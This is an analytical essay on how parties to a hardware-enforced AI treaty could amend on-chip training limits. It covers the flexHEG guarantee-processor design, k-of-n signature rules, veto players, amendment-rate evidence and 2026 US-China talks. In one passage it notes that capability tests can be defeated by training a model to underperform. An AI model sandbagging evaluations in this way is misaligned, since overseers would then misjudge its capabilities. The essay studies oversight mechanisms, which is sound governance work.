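# Decision rules for amending the hardware-enforced terms of a multilateral AI agreement

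## Treaty terms enforced by chips

An arms control treaty binds governments, which then have to restrain their own forces and factories. Some researchers have proposed that some terms of a treaty on artificial intelligence could instead run on the computer chips that AI developers use. A hardware-enforced term is an obligation that the chip itself carries out by blocking or limiting certain computations. The standard example is a limit on training runs, in which a developer runs thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months to build a large AI model. The chips would block any training run above an agreed amount of computation unless the developer had met set conditions, such as passing safety checks.

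No government has signed such a treaty, and in 2025 the hardware to enforce one existed only as designs and an early prototype. In these designs, the rules on the chip are software that the parties can replace as AI changes. The chip accepts a replacement only if it carries the right signatures, so deciding whose signatures to require is a political problem.

### The flexHEG design

The fullest proposal of this kind is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the concept, which originated with David Dalrymple, one of the paper's four co-authors. Two companion volumes cover the engineering and the international uses.

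Major powers hesitate to restrain their own AI industries without assurance that rivals are doing the same, yet inspections thorough enough to give that assurance would expose commercial and military secrets. A neutral inspector could solve the problem if all the major powers trusted it, but it is hard to think of an institution they would all trust that far. The flexHEG proposal would use a device in place of the inspector.

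Petrie and colleagues propose a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer that sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can read all data and instructions that enter or leave the AI chip, and it can encrypt and sign what goes out. A large training run spreads over thousands of chips, and no single chip does anything conspicuous. Guarantee processors in different machines therefore have to exchange signed messages, which they can trust, to establish what the whole cluster is doing. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rival governments can audit it for back doors.

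A secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. Sensors detect attempts to open it, for example by measuring the electrical resistance of a fine mesh in the wall. At minimum, the device then erases its secret keys so that nobody can use them to forge its reports. It can also destroy the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) ties the choice of response to what the chips are for. If they only report on how their owner has used them, visible damage is enough, since inspectors can find it. If they have to enforce rules on future use, an owner willing to be caught could break the enclosure and keep using the chip, so tampering has to disable it first.

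The on-chip policy, called a ruleset in the flexHEG proposal, is the set of machine-readable rules that the guarantee processor currently enforces. Under a training limit, the processor tracks the computation used to train a model and blocks any operation that would take the total past the threshold. The policy could set various conditions for going further. A designated authority might sign a licence for a particular run, or the policy might require regular capability tests and halt training if the developer skips one or the model scores above a set level. Petrie and colleagues concede that the tests are a weak point, since nobody yet knows how to make them robust against a developer who trains the model to underperform.

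The engineering is also unfinished. Petrie and Aarne judged in 2025 that state-backed attackers could probably defeat the best existing enclosures. They estimated that if manufacturers built the device into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace older ones in frontier development. Add-on components or firmware changes might take two to four years, if they proved easy to integrate. Anyone arguing about who should sign updates is making the large assumption that there will be a working device.

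### Why the limit counts operations

Limits on training are usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) would take a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second about 3,000 years, or forty thousand such chips about a month.

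Training compute is a rough proxy for how capable a model will be, and regulators in Europe and the United States had built rules around it by 2025. Chips can also measure it, unlike many things that governments care about more. For example, when a model searches a computer system for security flaws, the computation looks the same whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

Counting the operations performed across a whole cluster requires a way to avoid counting the same work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each guarantee processor keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work has contributed to the data it holds. It attaches this log to any data it sends to another chip. The receiving processor copies in any new entries and, where both logs have an entry for the same chip, keeps the higher figure. For example, if chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes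 the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and passes it back, a single running total would lead A to add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

A developer could also try to get around the limit by stopping training when it is reached and feeding the partly trained model back in as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne propose either auditing incoming data or forcing a delay before the chips can use it. They calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

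A developer could get around a limit on training operations by training several networks separately, each below the limit, and then joining them into one system, although Petrie and colleagues expect this to reduce performance. As training methods improve, the same number of operations also yields a more capable model, so a fixed limit will become a worse measure of the danger the parties had in mind when they agreed to it. A fixed limit would be much simpler to build and to trust, but this problem is a large part of the case for one that the parties can revise.

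### Reporting compliance and enforcing it

The same hardware could support either a verification-based or a ruleset-based agreement, two quite different types named in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025).

In a verification-based agreement, the states agree on norms, and the chips only produce evidence about whether each state is complying. For example, a cluster might issue a signed statement that a given model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. A state would still be physically able to train a larger model, but it is restrained by the expectation that the others will see the breach, or notice that the evidence has stopped coming, and retaliate, quite possibly by dropping the limits themselves.

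In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips apply the limit. A state that comes to regret the limit cannot lift it alone, because it cannot produce the other parties' signatures. The policy binds everyone until it expires or the parties agree on a new one. A state with its own chip factories could still leave by making chips without the device, but that takes time, and the others would have a chance to react.

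Aarne and Petrie lean towards the view that verification is sturdier than enforcement. They worry that a state could secretly bypass the device on many chips. Under enforcement, its rivals would stay locked to the rules while it raced ahead, and if it held a veto, it could refuse to sign any change that would release them. Under verification, the rivals could abandon the limits as soon as they detected the breach.

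In one simple model with two blocs, the agreement holds, roughly, if each bloc values winning an AI race at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power, if the first to defect has at most a 75% chance of winning, and if both think an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. A cruder calculation shows how these numbers fit together. If the existing balance is worth 1, victory 1.5 and defeat 0, defecting first is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, which is more than staying in. A catastrophe risk of about 11% lowers that to 1, and a slightly smaller risk is enough if catastrophe is worse than defeat. If the first defector instead has a 90% chance of winning, because its rivals need months to unlock their own chips, the catastrophe risk has to be about 26% before staying in looks better.

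The size of the head start matters a great deal, and Aarne and Petrie suspect that enforcement increases it. They make an exception for a world in which a few hours of rule-breaking could decide the contest, which they thought implausible in 2025. Petrie and colleagues likewise think that verification alone, with no compulsory updates, is probably the best way to preserve the privacy that the original idea offered.

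The question of who signs updates therefore arises mainly in ruleset-based agreements, the more contested of the two designs. It also matters more there, because losing a vote changes what a state's own chips will do. Under a verification-based agreement, a state that loses a vote on the norms can still run what it likes and take the consequences.

### From votes to signatures

The parties have to turn their voting rule into something a chip can check. They can do this with the same public-key cryptography that phone makers use to authenticate software updates. Each signer has a secret private key for signing and a matching public key that anyone can use to test whether a signature is genuine. Petrie and Aarne adapt this method to several signers. Combined with Aarne and Petrie's account of the parties' side, the procedure works as follows.

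1. Each approver, meaning a state or bloc whose signature counts, generates a pair of keys. The manufacturer builds all the public keys into the guarantee processor when it assembles the device.
2. The parties negotiate a new on-chip policy, say one that lowers the training limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and engineers turn it into a file.
3. Every approver in favour signs the file's hash, a short digital fingerprint that comes out differently if anyone alters the file at all.
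4. A chip's owner loads the file together with the signatures.
5. The guarantee processor computes the fingerprint for itself and goes through the signatures one by one. It skips any signer that is not on its list, skips a second signature from the same signer, and tests the remainder against the stored public keys.
6. When it has found k valid signatures, it accepts the file. If the signatures run out before that, it rejects the file and the old policy stays in force.

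Under a k-of-n rule, a change needs approval from k of the n approvers. The smallest group that can block a change, called the blocking minority, has n − k + 1 members. With five approvers, that is one member under a 5-of-5 rule (unanimity), two under 4-of-5, and three under 3-of-5. Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration requires every approver to sign.

A signature threshold on a chip does not exactly reproduce a treaty's voting rule. Many voting bodies count only the members present and voting, so an abstention does not count against a proposal. On a chip, the number of approvers, n, is fixed, and a missing signature has the same effect whether the approver refused, abstained, was absent or lost its key. Petrie and Aarne's procedure also counts signatures regardless of whose they are. A veto for a named party would need an extra check for that party's key, and weighted votes would need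 a sum of weights instead of a simple count, but neither change looks difficult to program.

The list of approvers and the number of signatures required, k, are set in software. Petrie and Aarne point out that an update could change either, and that different kinds of update could need different numbers of signatures. Unless the parties require more signatures to change these rules than to change the training limit, any coalition large enough to revise the limit could also remove another party's key from the list.

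### The diplomatic position in late 2026

The governments that would have to approve amendments are a long way from choosing a signature rule. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". President Trump told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". In mid-November VOA (2026) reported that the incident channel was not yet operational and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

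Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks mentions this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese news agency Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi used a much looser formula, calling on both countries to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

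These reports describe no joint control over chips by the US and Chinese governments, whose chip policies are diverging. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the chips it may still buy while it builds up its own supply. If that continues, a hardware-enforced agreement would need both Chinese and American manufacturers to fit the device, and neither state seems likely to agree to that without a say over the updates.

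In the most recent initiative, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use his country's G20 presidency to reach an international AI "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report relaying Politico in early December. Few people know what form the pact would take, and it would need the approval of both Washington and Beijing. Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

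Suppose an agreement used chips to enforce a training limit. If every approver had to sign a change, no state would find its chips blocked from work it had not agreed to give up, but a single holdout could keep an outdated limit in place for everyone. If a majority of signatures were enough, the parties could update the limit as the evidence changed, but a state in the minority would have to accept the new limit or start building different chips. Giving vetoes to one or two named powers would protect those powers and leave the other parties to judge how far to trust them. Governments have faced the same choice in treaties that were not enforced by chips, and some of those treaties are decades old, long enough to see how easily the parties could change them.

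## What revisability and credibility mean

The parties to a training limit would want to be able to change it when they have good reason to, but each would also want to know that the others will not change it at its expense. Revisability is how likely a change is to take effect, and how quickly, when the parties have good reason to make it. Credibility is how far a party can rely on the others not to change the terms against its interests or abandon them.

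The speed of revision matters because a correction that takes four years to negotiate may come too late to help. For a hardware-enforced term, the delay lasts until the chips apply the new on-chip policy, which could be some time after the vote. Credibility can also differ between parties, for example if only some hold a veto.

### Tightening and loosening

A state whose companies lead in AI may mostly fear tightening, since its rivals could vote to lower the training limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP to remove its advantage. A state that is behind accepted the limit because the leader was bound by it too, so it may mostly fear loosening. The leader might later press the other parties to raise the limit.

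A rule can protect against unwanted loosening of the limit without protecting against unwanted tightening, and vice versa. Suppose the chips accept a higher limit only with all five approvers' signatures, but a lower one with any three. Nobody can loosen the limit over the trailing state's objection, but three states can tighten it over the leader's. Swapping the two thresholds would protect the leader from tightening but leave the trailing state open to loosening.

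Requiring unanimity both to tighten and to loosen a limit protects every party from being outvoted, but the limit can still change in effect without a vote. A fixed limit becomes looser in practice as training methods improve, and if an on-chip policy expires with no successor, the chips become stricter or more permissive depending on the default.

### Why a rigid term may not be credible

A term is rigid if the parties find it hard to change. Rigidity usually helps credibility, but a term that nobody can change may stop fitting the circumstances, and then the parties have a reason to drop it. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required every state to agree to an amendment. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that the states never amended the Articles. In 1787 a convention drafted a replacement that would take effect once nine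 of the thirteen states had ratified it, and the Articles lapsed.

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, argues that if a political system cannot produce change, the government or the whole regime may have to be replaced, or judges and officials may start making the policy themselves. Under a chip agreement, a state that could not get the terms changed would probably build or buy hardware without the enforcement device.

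### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, gives the classic account of how to choose a voting rule. Its central chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, considers a group member who must pick a rule before knowing what the group will vote on, and who expects two kinds of cost.

External costs are the harm a member suffers from decisions made without its consent. They are highest if any single member can act for the whole group, and they fall as more members have to agree. Under unanimity they are zero, since the member can block anything that would hurt it. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rise with the number who must agree. Buchanan and Tullock also include in these costs the value of bargains the group fails to strike.

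If C(k) is a member's external cost when k of the n members must agree, and D(k) is its decision-making cost, the member prefers the k that minimises C(k) + D(k). That k need not be a simple majority. For signed updates, there is a separate reason to require more than half of the members, which is that two groups with no member in common then cannot each authorise a different on-chip policy, as two pairs could under a 2-of-5 rule.

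Decision-making costs rise steeply as a rule approaches unanimity. Under a less demanding rule, if one member asks too much for its vote, the others can seek another member's vote instead. Under unanimity no vote can be replaced, so each member can try to claim the whole gain from the agreement. Buchanan and Tullock expected members' rewards to be "directly proportionate to their stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness". A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, adds that it is easier to get any three members of a group of five to agree than to get all three members of a group of three, because two substitutes are available.

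They accepted that small groups might reach unanimity without much effort, and an AI agreement might have only a handful of approvers. But they also thought that a rational member would want something close to unanimity for decisions that could severely damage it, such as taking away its property rights, and might otherwise prefer to keep the matter outside the group's control. A vote on what a state's own chips may compute looks much like such a decision. The voting rule therefore affects which states join. If the threshold is too low, a state may prefer an unregulated race to the risk of being outvoted, and if it is too high, the agreement may be too cumbersome to be worth having.

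The theory relies on some assumptions that fit states badly. It assumes that members don't know which side they will be on in future votes and that there are no predictable permanent coalitions. Buchanan and Tullock wrote that their analysis has little relevance to a society sharply divided into groups, one of which has a clear advantage when the rules are chosen. The United States and China have a fair idea of which proposals each would oppose. Tsebelis remarks that people want stability if they like the status quo and change if they don't, so a state's view of the right threshold will probably depend on whether it likes the opening limit. Buchanan and Tullock also assume that members cannot leave the group. The economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli later dropped this assumption in a model of international organisations.

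### Five independent approvers

A small calculation gives a sense of how much the threshold matters. Suppose that there are n approvers, that each approves a given change with probability p, and that they decide independently. The probability that the change passes under a k-of-n rule is

P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways of choosing j approvers out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly j of them approve. With five approvers and p = 0.8, all five approve with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328, and exactly four approve with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410. A 4-of-5 rule accepts either result, so the change passes with probability 0.74.

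A change is warranted if the parties have good reason to make it. Suppose each approver supports a warranted change with probability 0.8 and an unwarranted one with probability 0.2. The last column below is for a warranted change that one state is certain to oppose and the other four each support with probability 0.8.

| Rule | Warranted change passes | Unwarranted change passes | Warranted change passes over one state's objection |
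|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-5 | 0.33 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.74 | 0.007 | 0.41 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.94 | 0.058 | 0.82 |

Unanimity blocks nearly every unwarranted change and about two-thirds of the warranted ones. Going from 5-of-5 to 4-of-5 raises the chance of passing a warranted change by 0.41 and the chance of passing an unwarranted one by 0.0064, a ratio of 64 to 1. Going from 4-of-5 to 3-of-5 raises these chances by another 0.20 and 0.051, a ratio of 4 to 1. If the two kinds of proposal come up equally often, unanimity is the best of these rules only if passing an unwarranted change does more than 64 times as much harm as missing a warranted one. If it does less than four times as much harm, 3-of-5 is best.

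These ratios depend heavily on how well the approvers can judge a proposal. If they approve 60% of warranted changes and 40% of unwarranted ones, the two ratios drop to about 3.4 and 1.5, and the case for unanimity gets much stronger. Judging a proposed limit may be hard because training compute is only a rough proxy for danger.

A change can be warranted for the group and still be bad for one member, and a state that leads in AI would know that it was likely to be that member. As the last column shows, its objection under 3-of-5 lowers the chance that the change passes only from 0.94 to 0.82.

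The figures also show that a more rigid rule can be less credible. Suppose the parties vote on one warranted and one unwarranted change, and there is a 10% chance that some state abandons the agreement if the warranted change fails. The chance that the parties either adopt the unwarranted change or lose the agreement is then about 6.7% under 5-of-5, 3.3% under 4-of-5 and 6.3% under 3-of-5. Unanimity, the most rigid rule, is slightly the least credible on these numbers. It becomes the most credible if the chance of abandonment is below about 1.6%. The real chance is unknown, but states that depended on the limit for their security would presumably be reluctant to leave.

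A rejected change can also be proposed again. If the approvers decided afresh each year, a warranted change would take about three years to pass on average under 5-of-5 and just over one year under 3-of-5. An unwarranted change proposed every year for ten years would pass at some point with probability 0.45 under 3-of-5, 0.07 under 4-of-5 and 0.003 under 5-of-5. A state that refused last year will probably refuse again, so these figures overstate how much repeated proposals help.

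### Blocs

Governments do not decide independently, because allies vote together and approvers who rely on the same technical assessment may all make the same mistake. If three of the five approvers always vote as one, they decide every vote under a 3-of-5 rule. A warranted change then passes with probability 0.80 and an unwarranted one with probability 0.20. With independent approvers, an unwarranted change would be less than a third as likely to pass.

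Under 4-of-5, the bloc needs one more vote, so a warranted change passes with probability 0.77 and an unwarranted one with probability 0.07, ten times the earlier figure. Under unanimity, the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.008. If the two remaining approvers also vote as one, there are effectively only two parties, and each can block a change under either rule, so the two rules give identical results.

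A voting threshold does not protect the other parties if one bloc can meet it alone. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* gives the example of Mexico before 1994, where a single party, the PRI, held a qualified majority and could change the constitution at will. States negotiating k and n would do well to check first whether any one bloc could supply k signatures on its own.

### Veto players

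Tsebelis's theory starts from what each party wants and does not use probabilities. A veto player is an individual or collective decision-maker whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The winset of the status quo is the set of changes that can defeat it. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), he argued that the potential for change falls as the number of veto players rises, as their positions move apart and as each collective player becomes more united.

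Suppose five states prefer training limits of 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and the current limit is 10²⁶. Each state prefers whichever limit is closer to its own, counting in powers of ten. The state that wants 10²⁵ will accept anything between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, and the two stricter states will accept everything in that range. Under 3-of-5, the winset runs from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. Under 4-of-5 it is empty, because the state that wants 10²⁶ already has its preferred limit and the state that wants 10²⁷ would accept only an increase.

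If the 3-of-5 rule is kept and the state that wants 10²⁴ gains a veto, the winset stays the same, because every possible change already needed that state's support. In Tsebelis's terms, the other players absorb this veto player. If the veto goes instead to the state that wants 10²⁷, the winset is empty. An added veto can never enlarge the winset, because a change must still satisfy everyone it had to satisfy before. A veto for a state with middling views may therefore reduce revisability very little, at least until the parties vote on an issue where its views are no longer in the middle.

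Whether an amendment passes depends as much on the current limit as on the decision rule. If alarming test results led every state to lower its preferred limit a hundredfold, all five would accept any limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, and the change could pass even under unanimity. Vetoes are most harmful when the evidence persuades some states but not others, which is probably the usual situation with AI risk.

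Whoever drafts the proposal also has an advantage. In the original example under 3-of-5, a state that could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer would propose 10²⁵ if that was its preferred limit, while the strictest state would propose a limit just above 10²⁴. The limit could therefore differ almost tenfold depending on who drafts the proposal.

An approver that never signs raises the share of the others who must agree. Tsebelis shows this for parliaments in which an "anti-system" party opposes every proposal, so that a requirement of four votes out of six becomes four out of five in practice. If one of five approvers never signs, a 4-of-5 rule requires all the others to agree.

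His example of a rule change is the Single European Act of 1987, which brought qualified majority voting into real use in the Council of Ministers, the European Community's main legislative body, where unanimity had been the norm. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. But the governments had changed the rule because they wanted a single market, so the new rule was probably only part of the cause.

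### Buying votes

Other states can change a state's position on a proposal by offering it something in return. The state that wants 10²⁷ might sign a lower limit in exchange for access to advanced chips or a trade concession. Such side payments would let some warranted changes pass under unanimity that would otherwise fail. They also give every approver a reason to hold out for a payment, which is the bargaining cost that Buchanan and Tullock described.

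Payments can also buy support for unwarranted changes, and a low threshold makes this cheaper. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a state that already has two other states' signatures needs no more. If it has only one, it can pay whichever of the remaining three asks for the least. Under unanimity, it has to satisfy all the remaining states, including the one that stands to lose the most.

### Whether amendment rules predict amendments

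If the threshold matters as much as these models imply, countries with demanding amendment rules should amend their constitutions less often. Donald Lutz found this pattern in a 1994 study of 82 constitutions, from the fifty US states and 32 countries. But *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis, 2021) reports that a later researcher had trouble applying Lutz's index of difficulty to new countries.

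In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton examined 790 past and present constitutions and found that measures of amendment rules were never statistically significant predictors of constitutional change. Amendment culture, which they defined as a "shared set of attitudes about the desirability of amendment", predicted change better. They also found that the existing indexes of amendment difficulty mostly disagreed with one another, which suggests that scholars had not been measuring the same thing.

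Their measure of culture, the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution, is a weak point. Tsebelis objects that the old rate is either irrelevant, because the country has new rules, or an earlier value of the variable being explained, in which case it absorbs the effect of the rules. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* (Blake, Cozza and colleagues, 2023) adds that countries often keep their amendment rules when they replace a constitution. What looks like the effect of culture could then be partly the effect of the old rules.

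Tsebelis built a new index of how hard constitutions are to amend in 94 democracies, leaving out other regimes because their rulers may ignore the rules. The index adds up the majorities that each elected body must reach. Greece, for example, requires votes in two successive parliaments, one by three-fifths and one by a simple majority, and scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Countries one standard deviation higher on the index amended their constitutions about a third of a standard deviation less often. This effect is modest, since a coefficient of that size in a regression with a single explanatory variable accounts for about 11% of the variation between countries.

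Countries with rigid rules rarely amended their constitutions, while those with flexible rules varied widely in how often they did. Tsebelis concludes that flexibility is necessary for frequent, significant amendment but does not guarantee it. In survey data from 57 democracies, Blake and colleagues likewise found that rigid rules reduced amendments, and that political trust and civic activism increased them. India and Spain both have fairly flexible rules by Tsebelis's index, yet India amends its constitution more than ten times as often. Blake and colleagues suggest that one reason may be Indians' greater confidence in their government, courts and parties.

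These studies count amendments, which is only a rough guide to revisability because a country may amend often for bad reasons, or seldom because its constitution needs few changes. Constitutions also bind people who share a state, whereas the governments approving an on-chip policy would be rivals with no common authority above them. The more cautious lesson probably still applies, which is that a high threshold can prevent revision, but lowering it cannot bring about revision when the parties distrust each other's reasons for proposing changes.

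## Unanimity and named vetoes

Four arrangements are easy to confuse because each can let a single state block a change. Under unanimity of all parties, every state that has joined must approve, as under the Articles of Confederation. Under unanimity of a small set of approvers, a few states must all approve, and the change binds the others as well. A named veto lets particular states block a measure that otherwise has enough votes to pass. A resolution of the UN Security Council, for example, needs nine of fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. Consensus is a practice in which the chair declares a proposal adopted if nobody formally objects.

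Consensus allows a proposal to pass when some states stay silent, whereas unanimity requires every state to approve it. Suppose each of five states independently supports a proposal with probability 0.8, has no strong view with probability 0.15 and objects with probability 0.05. Under consensus, the proposal passes if nobody objects, so its probability of passing is 0.95⁵ = 0.77. If all five states have to sign and the indifferent ones don't, the probability is 0.8⁵ = 0.33. Governments used to consensus would find the rule much stricter once engineers had implemented it as five required signatures, unless they also agreed to sign whatever nobody opposed.

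Named vetoes can be added to the earlier example, in which five independent approvers each support a warranted change with probability 0.8 and an unwarranted one with probability 0.2.

| Rule | Warranted change passes | Unwarranted change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.94 | 0.058 |
| 3-of-5, one named veto | 0.78 | 0.036 |
| 3-of-5, two named vetoes | 0.63 | 0.020 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.74 | 0.007 |
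| 5-of-5 | 0.33 | 0.0003 |

On these numbers, a plain 4-of-5 rule passes more warranted changes and fewer unwarranted ones than a 3-of-5 rule with two named vetoes. Named vetoes screen out bad changes poorly because they stop only those a named state opposes. They do fully protect the states that hold them, whereas any state can be outvoted under 4-of-5.

### The case for approver consensus

Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration requires unanimity among a small set of approvers, which they expect to be major states or blocs with real bargaining power. Their argument starts with the risk that a group in control of the on-chip policy could write a rule that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state, either because of a political quarrel or to force a leading developer to share its technology.

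A permanent ban on unfair updates would have to define unfairness precisely enough for a chip to test. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can do this robustly, and they seem right, since a hostile coalition could present a discriminatory rule as a technical safety measure. Protection therefore has to come from rules about who must agree to an update, rather than limits on what it may contain.

A voting rule fully protects a state only if the state can block a change without help. If 67 of 100 votes are enough to pass a change, a state needs 34 votes to block one. (Aarne and Petrie give the figure as n − k, which would be 33, but the other 67 votes could still pass the change.) Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to bargain for a blocking share. At a threshold of 67, at most two states can have one, because three would need 102 votes. For five states to have one each, the threshold would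 have to be at least 81. If every major state gets a blocking share, the majority rule in effect requires unanimity among them, which is why Aarne and Petrie concentrate on approver consensus.

They conclude that requiring every approver to sign will ensure that new rules reflect genuine international agreement about the risks and that no group can use the chips against a rival. Both claims need qualifying. A signature shows only that a government preferred signing to not signing. It may have signed because another state paid or pressed it to, and it may have no view about the risk.

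The signature rule also protects only the approvers against rivals. If the United States and China were the only approvers, the rule would not stop them from agreeing to throttle chips used in India or France. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could form a bloc that acts as a single approver. The bloc would have a veto, but its members would not, and it would need its own voting rule to decide when to sign.

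Aarne and Petrie also see some merit in letting a large majority overrule a single state, since this could stop one state from accumulating too much power. They think states might accept such a rule if they were unsure which of them would be overruled. The United States and China are probably not unsure enough about this to accept the rule.

### The cost of more approvers

Aarne and Petrie concede that under unanimity the approver most willing to take risks determines how cautious the rules are, because a new restriction can't pass until that state is convinced. They also expect decisions to slow as the number of approvers grows, which could be a serious problem when AI is developing quickly.

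Suppose the approvers are choosing between a lax limit and a strict one, and agree on the chance that the lax limit leads to a catastrophe. Each prefers the strict limit if that chance exceeds its own risk tolerance, which is drawn at random from a uniform distribution between 0 and 20%. Under unanimity, the group moves from lax to strict only if the chance exceeds the highest tolerance among them. For n approvers, the highest tolerance averages 20 × n/(n + 1) per cent, which is 13% for two approvers, 17% for five and 18% for ten.

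If the chips start with the strict limit, the result reverses and the most cautious approver decides. The approvers will loosen the limit only if the estimate is below the lowest tolerance in the group, which averages 7% for two approvers and 3% for five. So the first drawback Aarne and Petrie identify depends on the initial policy being permissive.

If all five approvers must agree, the parties would on average keep whichever limit they started with for any estimate between about 3% and 17%. If three of the five are enough, the group switches between limits at the same estimate in either direction, 10% on average, so the opening limit makes no difference. States that expect to need unanimity later should therefore bargain much harder over the opening limit, which could delay the agreement.

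Adding approvers also makes amendment much slower. In the earlier example, five approvers voting afresh each year needed about three attempts on average to pass a warranted change. Two would need 1.6 and ten would need 9.3. Real governments would negotiate between votes, which should help, but they would also have more partners to satisfy. Keeping the group small has a drawback too, since Aarne and Petrie expect it to be harder to persuade smaller states to join an agreement whose rules they cannot influence.

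### An approver that has escaped the rules

Aarne and Petrie worry about secret cheating, which is the hardest case for approver consensus. If one approver secretly frees its own chips, the others cannot lift the restrictions on theirs without its signature.

The cheating state could stall without openly refusing, by denying the accusation, asking for more evidence and agreeing to inspections slowly. Every month of delay would add to its lead. An innocent state might behave similarly if it thought its rivals had invented the accusation to get out of the limits, so a refusal to sign would be weak evidence of cheating.

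The veto also makes cheating more attractive. In Aarne and Petrie's two-bloc model, if winning is worth 1.5 and there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, defecting is worth 0.95 to a state with a 70% chance of winning and 1.22 to a state with a 90% chance, compared with 1 for staying in. If holding a veto lengthened the defector's head start enough to raise its chance of winning from 70% to 90%, a stable agreement would become unstable. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the direction of the effect is fairly clear.

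If the cheating state had no veto, its rivals could free themselves once enough of them had signed, but if it had one, they would need chips without the enforcement device, which take time to make. Aarne and Petrie mention that the parties could spread the chip supply chain so that no state or bloc could make chips alone. This would make the agreement harder to abandon, but it would also trap the honest states for longer. Aarne and Petrie fear that trapped states might take drastic and destabilising action, and think the mere possibility could make enforcement by chips unacceptable to many key states.

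The parties could try to solve this with a release clause that lets all the approvers but one lift the restrictions. With five approvers, any four could lift them if the fifth cheated. They could also do so if the fifth had complied, so each approver would in effect lose its veto over loosening. The problem is worse with only two approvers, because either state could lift the restrictions alone whenever it liked. The agreement would then rest on verification and the fear of retaliation, as it would without hardware enforcement.

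A chip can count signatures but has no way to detect which state cheated. With two approvers, any signature rule that lets an honest state leave when its partner cheats also lets a dishonest state leave. A third approver could break the tie, but both states would have to trust it, and the device was supposed to remove the need to find a party that everyone trusts.

### A veto over frontier development

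Some would see the power to block as an advantage. Aarne and Petrie consider an arrangement in which any approver could halt the whole AI industry by declining to sign. The argument is that frontier AI could affect all of humanity, and might even threaten its survival, so development should proceed only with the consent of every major stakeholder. They think this would be most feasible if the parties could separate the chips used for AI research from those that run finished systems. A veto would then stop new development without switching off services people depend on.

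When parties can veto changes to a limit, the current limit stays in force if they disagree. Under a veto over development, the work stops if they disagree, so the most cautious approver sets the level of risk, whatever the opening policy was.

Whether this is reasonable depends on how the harms of the two errors compare. In the earlier example with five approvers, unanimity was the best rule only if an unwarranted change did more than 64 times as much harm as missing a warranted one. People who think one mistaken approval could cause human extinction will easily accept that ratio, but people who expect AI accidents to be serious yet recoverable will not, especially if the delay also holds up medical research.

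The argument assumes that states would withhold consent because they were worried about safety, but a state that was behind in AI might do so to gain time to catch up. A veto over development also makes the circumvention problem worse, because a state that had bypassed the controls on its own chips could stop its rivals' development altogether. Such a veto therefore requires more confidence in the hardware than a veto only over changes to the rules.

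### The MIRI draft agreement

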